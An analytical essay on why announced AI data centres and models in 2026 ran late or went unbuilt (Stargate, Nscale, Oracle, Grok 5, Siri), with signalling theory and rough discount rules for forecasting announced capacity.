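In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that builders expected to open about 12 gigawatts of American data centres that year but had only about 5 gigawatts under construction. The numbers came from the research firm Sightline Climate. Other outlets soon turned them into the claim that half of the year's data centres were delayed or cancelled.

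The Yeshiva World's *AI BUILDOUT STUMBLES* (2026) reports a later count of at least 47 large American projects delayed or cancelled during 2026. The article summarises an investigation without naming who carried it out, and says analysts think only about 35% of the planned pipeline has a realistic chance of completion. The figure of 47 is hard to use because the article doesn't give the total number of projects, and a building that opens two months late counts the same as one that is never built.

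Knuhtsen and colleagues had already disputed the April claim in June. They argue that Sightline's data leave out most of what is being built. By their satellite count, the two largest cloud companies had more than 5 gigawatts under construction, not including anything built by outside developers. They also argue that almost all the supposedly late capacity had never got beyond an announcement, so no careful forecaster would have expected it in 2026.

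As evidence, they cite their own forecasts of North American capacity at the end of 2026. Over six months, they changed these forecasts by only about 1% for data centres that the big cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for space that other firms build and rent out.

Small revisions show that a forecast was stable, but not that companies met the dates they had announced, because Knuhtsen and colleagues discount those dates before forecasting. SemiAnalysis also sells the data, so it has an interest in showing that free estimates are worthless. But its method of checking permits and satellite images site by site is much better than collecting press releases.

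The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because both expect most announced capacity never to be built. They differ over whether to call that a delay. In April, the operator of the Texas grid was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts of new connections, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of that to be phantom demand from data centres. This leaves about a quarter of the requested capacity, a lower share than the 35% that the October article calls realistic.

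### What a real delay looks like

Some well-funded projects are late too, including one of Stargate's. The New Mexico campus was going to run on gas turbines, but its developers had trouble staying under the pollution limit above which they would have faced a much stricter review. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute far less. The fuel cells still need gas, but in March the state had refused to let the only planned pipeline cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of its route.

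Oracle said in June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI expects the campus to be completed at the end of 2028, and SemiAnalysis doesn't expect it to have any power before 2029. The project has customers and money, but these aren't enough to get it the pipeline it needs.

Inexperience causes other delays. DataOne, a developer with no earlier data centre in the United States, promised the cloud company Nebius 100 megawatts in New Jersey by the end of 2025, but only about 25 megawatts was running in mid-December. Its first 50-megawatt building took ten or eleven months instead of the planned four. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider that very fast for the industry, so the problem was more the unrealistic schedule than slow construction.

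Companies sometimes expand their plans as well. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX raised its estimate of the capacity it will build in 2027 from 10 to about 13 gigawatts. They had identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts, and SpaceX had 3.6 gigawatts under construction in November. SpaceX already runs the world's largest AI data centre, so its estimate deserves more weight than a newcomer's. But more than two thirds of the 13 gigawatts was not yet under construction two months before 2027 began.

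### The November elections

Data centres became a major issue in the American elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). Two days later, American shares lost about $2.5 trillion in value on fears of slower construction, according to *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* (Reuters, 2026).

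OpenAI's executives met the day after the vote to discuss whether to revise how much computing they expect to have in 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal, reported no decision to cut, postpone or cancel anything. On 6 November Friar said the expansion would go ahead.

The company also promised the towns around its future sites that it would pay in full for the sites' electricity and for grid improvements, publish its construction plans, stop using non-disclosure agreements with officials and draw less power when demand is high. These promises may win over some residents, but they also add to the cost of each gigawatt.

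In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed local bans as measures that mostly affect places with no data centres. Maine's legislature, for instance, passed the first statewide ban, but the state had less than 5 megawatts planned, and the governor vetoed the ban. That argument is now weaker. By July, local officials had proposed more than 120 moratoriums in 38 states, according to Fortune (2026). In November, opponents of data centres won elections in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where OpenAI has some of its largest plans.

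Still, the elections probably threaten data centres due in 2028 or later more than those due in 2027. Epoch AI expects Stargate to add three buildings in 2027, all at Shackelford, with 420 megawatts of IT power in total. Those buildings are under construction, and their gas plant got its permit two weeks after the vote. The later buildings at Shackelford, the Ohio campus and a planned site in Georgia are at greater risk because they still need years of construction and approvals.

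Texas is an example of this uncertainty. In the week of that permit, the state approved about 5 gigawatts of gas plants for data centres after a two-month pause. But the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised during the campaign to halt all data-centre permits until the state has new safeguards.

### How large projects usually go

Most large projects run late or over budget. The researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected the results of more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and that 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The average cost overrun was 120% for nuclear power plants, 73% for IT projects, 62% for buildings and 1% for solar farms.

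Flyvbjerg measures projects from the final decision to build. By that standard, most of the announced data centres that are never built aren't failed projects, because nobody had decided to build them. It would also be unfair to measure Stargate's delay from the White House event, when only Abilene was under way.

Abilene is ordinary by this measure. Crusoe finished the first two buildings in about a year, faster than any other project that Cleanview has measured. It planned to finish the next two in March 2026, a year after starting them, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that they still weren't online in June. Oracle had delivered them by 10 September, so they were between three and six months late. The whole site took about 29 months from the first land clearing, near the top of the 24 to 30 months that Epoch AI finds typical for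 reaching a gigawatt.

Amazon did better at New Carlisle, its site for Anthropic. The two projects started at around the same time, and Amazon's, which used grid power, passed one gigawatt in March 2026. OpenAI's partners chose to build their own gas plants because they expected to wait years for a grid connection. At Abilene, faults in the power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter.

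The gas plants are expensive too. Crusoe's chief executive puts its buildings at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the power plant but not the chips, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building with a grid connection. Crusoe may have planned for the higher cost from the start, so the difference doesn't show an overrun. Nobody has published the budget that Abilene's builders approved, so an overrun can't be calculated.

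Flyvbjerg attributes the good record of solar farms to repetition, because builders get better as they install the same panel thousands of times. Abilene's eight nearly identical buildings should benefit in the same way. The data centres' power supplies are more like the projects that go badly wrong. The Shackelford plant will link 620 gas engines, and the 2.45-gigawatt fuel cell installation in New Mexico will be far larger than those its manufacturer usually supplied before the AI boom.

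On present evidence, AI data centres don't fall behind schedule more than other large projects once construction has started. But the sample is small and favours sites that got far enough to show up in satellite images. Epoch AI also warns that some companies call a site "operational" on the first day it draws power, while others wait until its computers go online. To estimate how much computing a developer will have in a year, a planner should probably count only buildings that already have a roof and a power supply, and allow them a few extra months.

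## Announced models, missed dates and a developer's credibility

In March 2026 the British cloud company Nscale announced that Microsoft had signed a letter of intent to rent up to 1.35 gigawatts at its West Virginia campus. Nscale then applied to sell its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. By early November Microsoft had pulled out, according to *风口浪尖的数据中心，开始放低姿态* (字母榜, 2026). An early announcement can help a company even if little comes of it, which is one reason so many announced projects never get built.

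### Why developers announce early

Developers announce future models mainly to raise money, because they need investors to pay for something that doesn't exist yet, as Anthropic asked them to do in 2023. Nscale's share prospectus listed contracts worth $103.4 billion, of which only $2.6 billion were in operation, according to 张 in *AI数据中心泡沫将近？*. With revenue of $141 million in the first half of 2026, Nscale could hardly have sought a valuation of about $30 billion without those contracts.

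Developers also need chips and electricity, and their suppliers plan years ahead. A utility has to decide whether to build new power lines before it knows which data centres will be built. Asking early improves a developer's chance of a connection, and asking for too much carries little penalty. Some developers appear to request power for the same data centre in several places.

Announcements help with hiring, because researchers want to work where they will have the most computing power. They can also deter rivals and help a developer keep customers. If customers believe a much better model is two months away, they may put off signing a long contract with a competitor.

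Politicians like large announcements too. Microsoft agreed to rent computing at Nscale's planned site in Loughton, near London, in one of several deals announced during President Trump's 2025 state visit to Britain. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) reports that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, cited Loughton as the country's largest "sovereign" AI data centre. The companies and the government got the publicity years before anyone could tell whether the site would have power.

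### When an announcement carries information

Strong and weak developers both benefit from being believed. In the signalling theory that the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s, a statement helps outsiders tell them apart only if a weak developer would lose more than it gained by making it falsely.

Suppose an announcement is worth B to a developer, missing the promised date costs it K, and it has a probability p of meeting the date. Announcing pays if

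B > (1 − p) × K

Suppose the benefit of announcing a model, B, is $1 billion, and a strong developer has an 80% chance of meeting the announced date while a weak one has a 20% chance. If missing the date costs less than $1.25 billion, both will announce, and outsiders can't tell from the announcements which developer is strong. If it costs between $1.25 billion and $5 billion, only the strong developer will announce. Above $5 billion, neither will, so a very harsh penalty would deter honest developers too.

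By this standard a letter of intent is very weak evidence, and even a contract can be weak. Anthropic's agreement with Nscale is worth up to $44.6 billion, but Anthropic can leave without further obligation, and the West Virginia campus it depends on has no financing yet. Broadcom's promise to cover up to $29 billion of investors' losses on Anthropic's chips is much stronger evidence that the chips will be used, because Broadcom would have to pay if Anthropic didn't.

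After the November elections, OpenAI offered a commitment of this stronger kind. For campuses it will own and operate, it promised to put up financial security before utilities spend large sums, so that other electricity customers won't pay if it delays, shrinks or cancels a project. Unlike a promise of new jobs, this makes cancelling more expensive for OpenAI.

### Grok 5

At an investment conference in November 2025, Elon Musk said that xAI's next large model, Grok 5, would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. He had also said that it would be the world's smartest AI on every measure, by a significant margin. At the end of 2025, xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still unreleased on 7 December, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

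On 10 November Musk admitted that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and said Grok 5 might surpass it in another two or three months. Even if he is right, Grok 5 will be at least nine months late.

xAI's smaller models slipped too. In June Musk said the company would release a model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). A month later he expected Grok 4.6 around 7 August and Grok 4.7 a few weeks after that, as Mullick (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*. In December, several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing. If each version number stands for one of the promised models, xAI got through about three in more than five months.

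These delays have had no obvious financial consequence. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing from about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, some of it from the Colossus 2 data centre where Grok 5 is in training. The company can earn money from its chips even if its own model is late. Many people may also have doubted Musk's dates from the start, in which case neither announcing nor missing them made much difference to him.

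Musk put the chance that Grok 5 would reach AGI at about 10%, an estimate that no outcome could prove wrong.

### Siri

Apple's delay in releasing AI features led to a settlement. The company showed a more personal version of its voice assistant Siri in June 2024 and advertised it when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September. The features were expected in spring 2025, but in March Apple postponed them and withdrew the advertisements. In May 2026, *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) still described them as never having shipped.

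By then Apple had agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action for false advertising and unfair competition. Americans who bought an eligible iPhone between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025 can claim $25 per device, or up to $95 depending on the number of claims, according to *Apple Intelligence Settlement* (Levine, 2026). The deadline for claims is 21 December 2026.

The $250 million is roughly a day's profit for Apple, so it would be a weak deterrent by itself. The figure also leaves out any customers who will now wait for a feature to arrive before they buy the phone, and nobody has published a good estimate of their number.

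Apple had to pay because people had spent hundreds of dollars on a phone whose advertisements promised the features, whereas nobody had bought Grok 5. So the cost of a missed date depends largely on whether anyone relied on it and can sue.

### Reputation or ordinary financial risk

Investors and partners may pull back because they no longer believe what a company tells them, which is a loss of reputation. They may also pull back because the company has too much debt or its market has weakened, even if it has always been honest. Comparing the company with similar ones over the same period is one way to tell these causes apart.

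Nscale's reputation seems at first to have suffered badly. The company had committed to about 1,346 megawatts of computing capacity but had only 55 running, and its main Norwegian site was six months late, with 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts in use. In October some investors said a valuation of $16 billion to $19 billion was more likely than the $30 billion it wanted. *Nscale prüft eine Verschiebung des Börsengangs auf 2027* (Dobler, 2026) reports that the company is considering postponing its share sale until 2027.

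But investors had plenty of reasons besides Nscale's missed dates to offer less. Its planned listing was the fifth by an AI data-centre business to run into trouble within a month. The Australian company Firmus cut its price by 25% and still had to withdraw. Nscale had also lost $1.02 billion in half a year, about seven times its revenue.

Microsoft's retreats from Nscale are also mixed evidence. Microsoft left Loughton after grid officials reportedly told Nscale that the site would have no power until the 2030s. It also declined an option on 700 megawatts in Texas, but it did so months before the news came out and kept its existing agreement there, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). Both companies say their partnership continues.

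A better sign of lost trust is that Microsoft has sent staff to sites run by Nscale and two similar companies, Nebius and IREN, to check that they are building what they promised. 字母榜 reports that Microsoft is also discussing whether to sign more contracts of this kind. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, has complained on several earnings calls that late capacity from other companies disrupted its spending plans. This distrust extends to a whole group of suppliers, so even one that delivered on time might have trouble winning a contract.

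IREN offers the closest thing to a test of how a single delay affects a company's share price. On 5 November it postponed some capacity from the end of the year to January or possibly the end of February, partly because Microsoft had asked for changes to the network. Its shares fell about 17% that day. Nebius fell about 15% and CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI chips, about 10%, as fears of slower construction hit the whole sector. The delay explains at most the 2 to 7 percentage points by which IREN fell further than the other two. It may explain none of that gap, because IREN also still needed to secure $6 billion, and it is unclear whether investors learned of the delay before trading closed.

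### Oracle and its OpenAI contract

Most of Oracle's troubles are ordinary financial risk. S&P called OpenAI a key credit risk when it downgraded Oracle in July, as 董 reports in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. OpenAI accounted for about half of the $638 billion of work customers had contracted from Oracle. If OpenAI failed, Oracle would be left with data centres that nobody was paying for, even if it had finished every building on time.

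*AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a very pessimistic analysis of Oracle, reports that by November insuring $10 million of the company's debt against default cost about $300,000 a year, up from less than $60,000 twelve months before. An $18 billion loan for Oracle's New Mexico campus, which does not yet have its gas pipeline, traded at 90 cents on the dollar. The average price of a sample of data-centre bonds had fallen from 101.5 cents in June to 94.7 in October. The New Mexico loan was less than five cents below that average, and part of the gap presumably reflects the missing pipeline rather than distrust of Oracle's word.

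There is better evidence that Oracle's statements have lost some credibility. On 28 October it promised to raise no more than $20 billion in new capital through its 2030 financial year, apart from refinancing old debt, and its shares rose 10.7%. Five days later it set out to raise the whole $20 billion at once, and the shares fell 8.8% that day, as Ehsan (2026) describes in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*.

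Oracle hadn't broken its promise, but many investors had probably taken the cap to mean that it would raise money slowly, or perhaps not need all of it. The new shares would add less than 3% to the total, so dilution alone can't explain the fall. But Moadel (2026) reports in *Oracle Rallies 6%* that the shares rose 6% the next day, recovering about three fifths of the loss. If the episode damaged management's credibility, the damage was mostly small or brief.

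The bonds had a more lasting cost. The spread Oracle paid over US Treasury yields was 1.45 to 1.75 percentage points wider than in February, which adds about $160 million a year in interest on $10 billion of debt. Only part of that increase is specific to Oracle, because lenders had become warier of AI borrowers in general.

On 20 November Oracle announced that it had all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract and that any reports to the contrary would be wrong. Its shares rose by up to 3.3% after hours (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). That is much less than the response to the October promise, but the statement also contained less news. It still carries some information because Oracle has used up its cap, so any further large share sale before 2030 would plainly break its word.

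### Officials and residents

Public officials have also begun to check what developers tell them. In Texas, 138 data centres had qualified for a tax exemption by July 2026. The state had audited 20 of them, and six had failed to meet the conditions, at least four because they had created too few jobs. In August the governor ordered an audit of all data centres waiting for a grid connection. Pennsylvania took AI data centres off its fast track for permits and made their developers pay for new power equipment.

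One company's empty promise can delay an honest developer's project. Residents object to data centres partly because of broken promises, but also because of noise, pollution and higher electricity bills, which a data centre can bring even if its owner keeps its promises.

### Shortfalls that cost little

Companies that miss a target can often still raise more money, since a developer that promises a hundredfold improvement and delivers a tenfold one may still be an excellent investment. OpenAI's partners fell short of their goal for Stargate in 2025, yet in 2026 OpenAI leased a campus in Ohio as large as the whole original plan. No known training run has cost close to the $10 billion that Dario Amodei forecast, but investors cared more about Anthropic's revenue and the quality of its models, and have given the company $141 billion.

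An ambitious announcement can also help make itself true. Suppose a campus needs a customer, a lender and a power supplier, and each will commit only if it expects the other two to. None of them commits until a credible company announces the project and all three believe it. They then sign, and the project goes ahead. They may all have been right to expect it to succeed, even though it would have failed if they had expected it to fail.

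The same dependence can make a project fail. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's order book, so if either left, lenders would have less reason to finance the sites that the other needs. A project also needs a grid connection, and even a widely believed announcement can't create one.

Announcing too little is also risky. A developer that understates its needs may find that others have taken the chips and power, as Anthropic did when it had to rent computing at short notice in 2026. It can also lose credibility by spending more than it said it would. After talks with Oracle, S&P had to raise its forecast of Oracle's 2027 capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion. S&P said it was routinely "playing catch up" and called Oracle a "show me" story, according to Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*.

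### How far to discount an announced budget

The discount for an announcement should depend on how far construction has progressed, because a half-finished building is far more likely to open than a site that has only been announced. The table gives rough starting values for the share of an announced sum that a developer will have spent by the promised date.

| Stage of the project | Share to count | Reason |
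|---|---|---|
| Plan or letter of intent | 25% | about a quarter of requested grid connections in Texas look real |
| Signed contract with financing | 60% | a judgement, because permits and power can still hold it up |
| Under construction with a power supply | 90% | such sites mostly open, often a few months late |

Suppose a developer announces $100 billion of data centres over four years. Of that, $50 billion is only planned, $30 billion has contracts and financing, and $20 billion is under construction. By these values, about $48 billion would be spent on time.

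If the developer divided that money between research, final training runs and serving customers as Anthropic and OpenAI have, only about $3 billion would go to final training runs for several models.

A company's own record should count for more than these averages once it is long enough. Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to be reliable, meeting 80% of its dates, or unreliable, meeting 20%. After one missed date, the chance that it is reliable falls from 50% to 20%. But if a shortage of grid connections makes reliable developers miss 60% of their dates and unreliable ones 80%, the chance falls only to 43%. A forecaster should therefore ask what caused a delay before blaming the developer.

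Announced dates and budgets need separate discounts. Projects under construction usually finish later than planned but cost at least as much, so discounting their budgets would be a mistake. The large cloud companies pay for much of their construction from existing businesses and sometimes spend more than they announced, so their forecasts deserve a much smaller discount than those of a start-up that still has to find a lender.

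### Why a late project says little about scale

Nobody can tell how much capability a project's budget bought until the developer has trained and tested the model. A late model or data centre therefore doesn't show that spending more on AI doesn't work, though people sometimes treat it as a sign of that.

Several things other than diminishing returns could have delayed Grok 5. By April 2026 xAI was also training a 10-trillion-parameter model, and Musk did not say whether that or the 6-trillion-parameter one would become Grok 5. In August he said the company planned to add the past 25 years of SpaceX's data to the training. xAI's engineers also spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running models. Grok 4.7 was late too, and 凤凰网's *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026) reports Musk's explanation that xAI had probably penalised long answers too heavily in reinforcement learning,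 so the model stopped too soon on hard problems.

A delay is still weak evidence that scale doesn't work, because developers tend to hold back models that disappoint them. Suppose 70% of very large projects run late if scale works and 80% if it doesn't. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should then respond to a delay by raising their estimate that scale doesn't work from 50% to only 53%.

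A finished model that used all its planned compute and still did worse than a cheaper one would be much stronger evidence. Meta's Behemoth came closer to that than Grok 5 has, but its failure may have had other causes.
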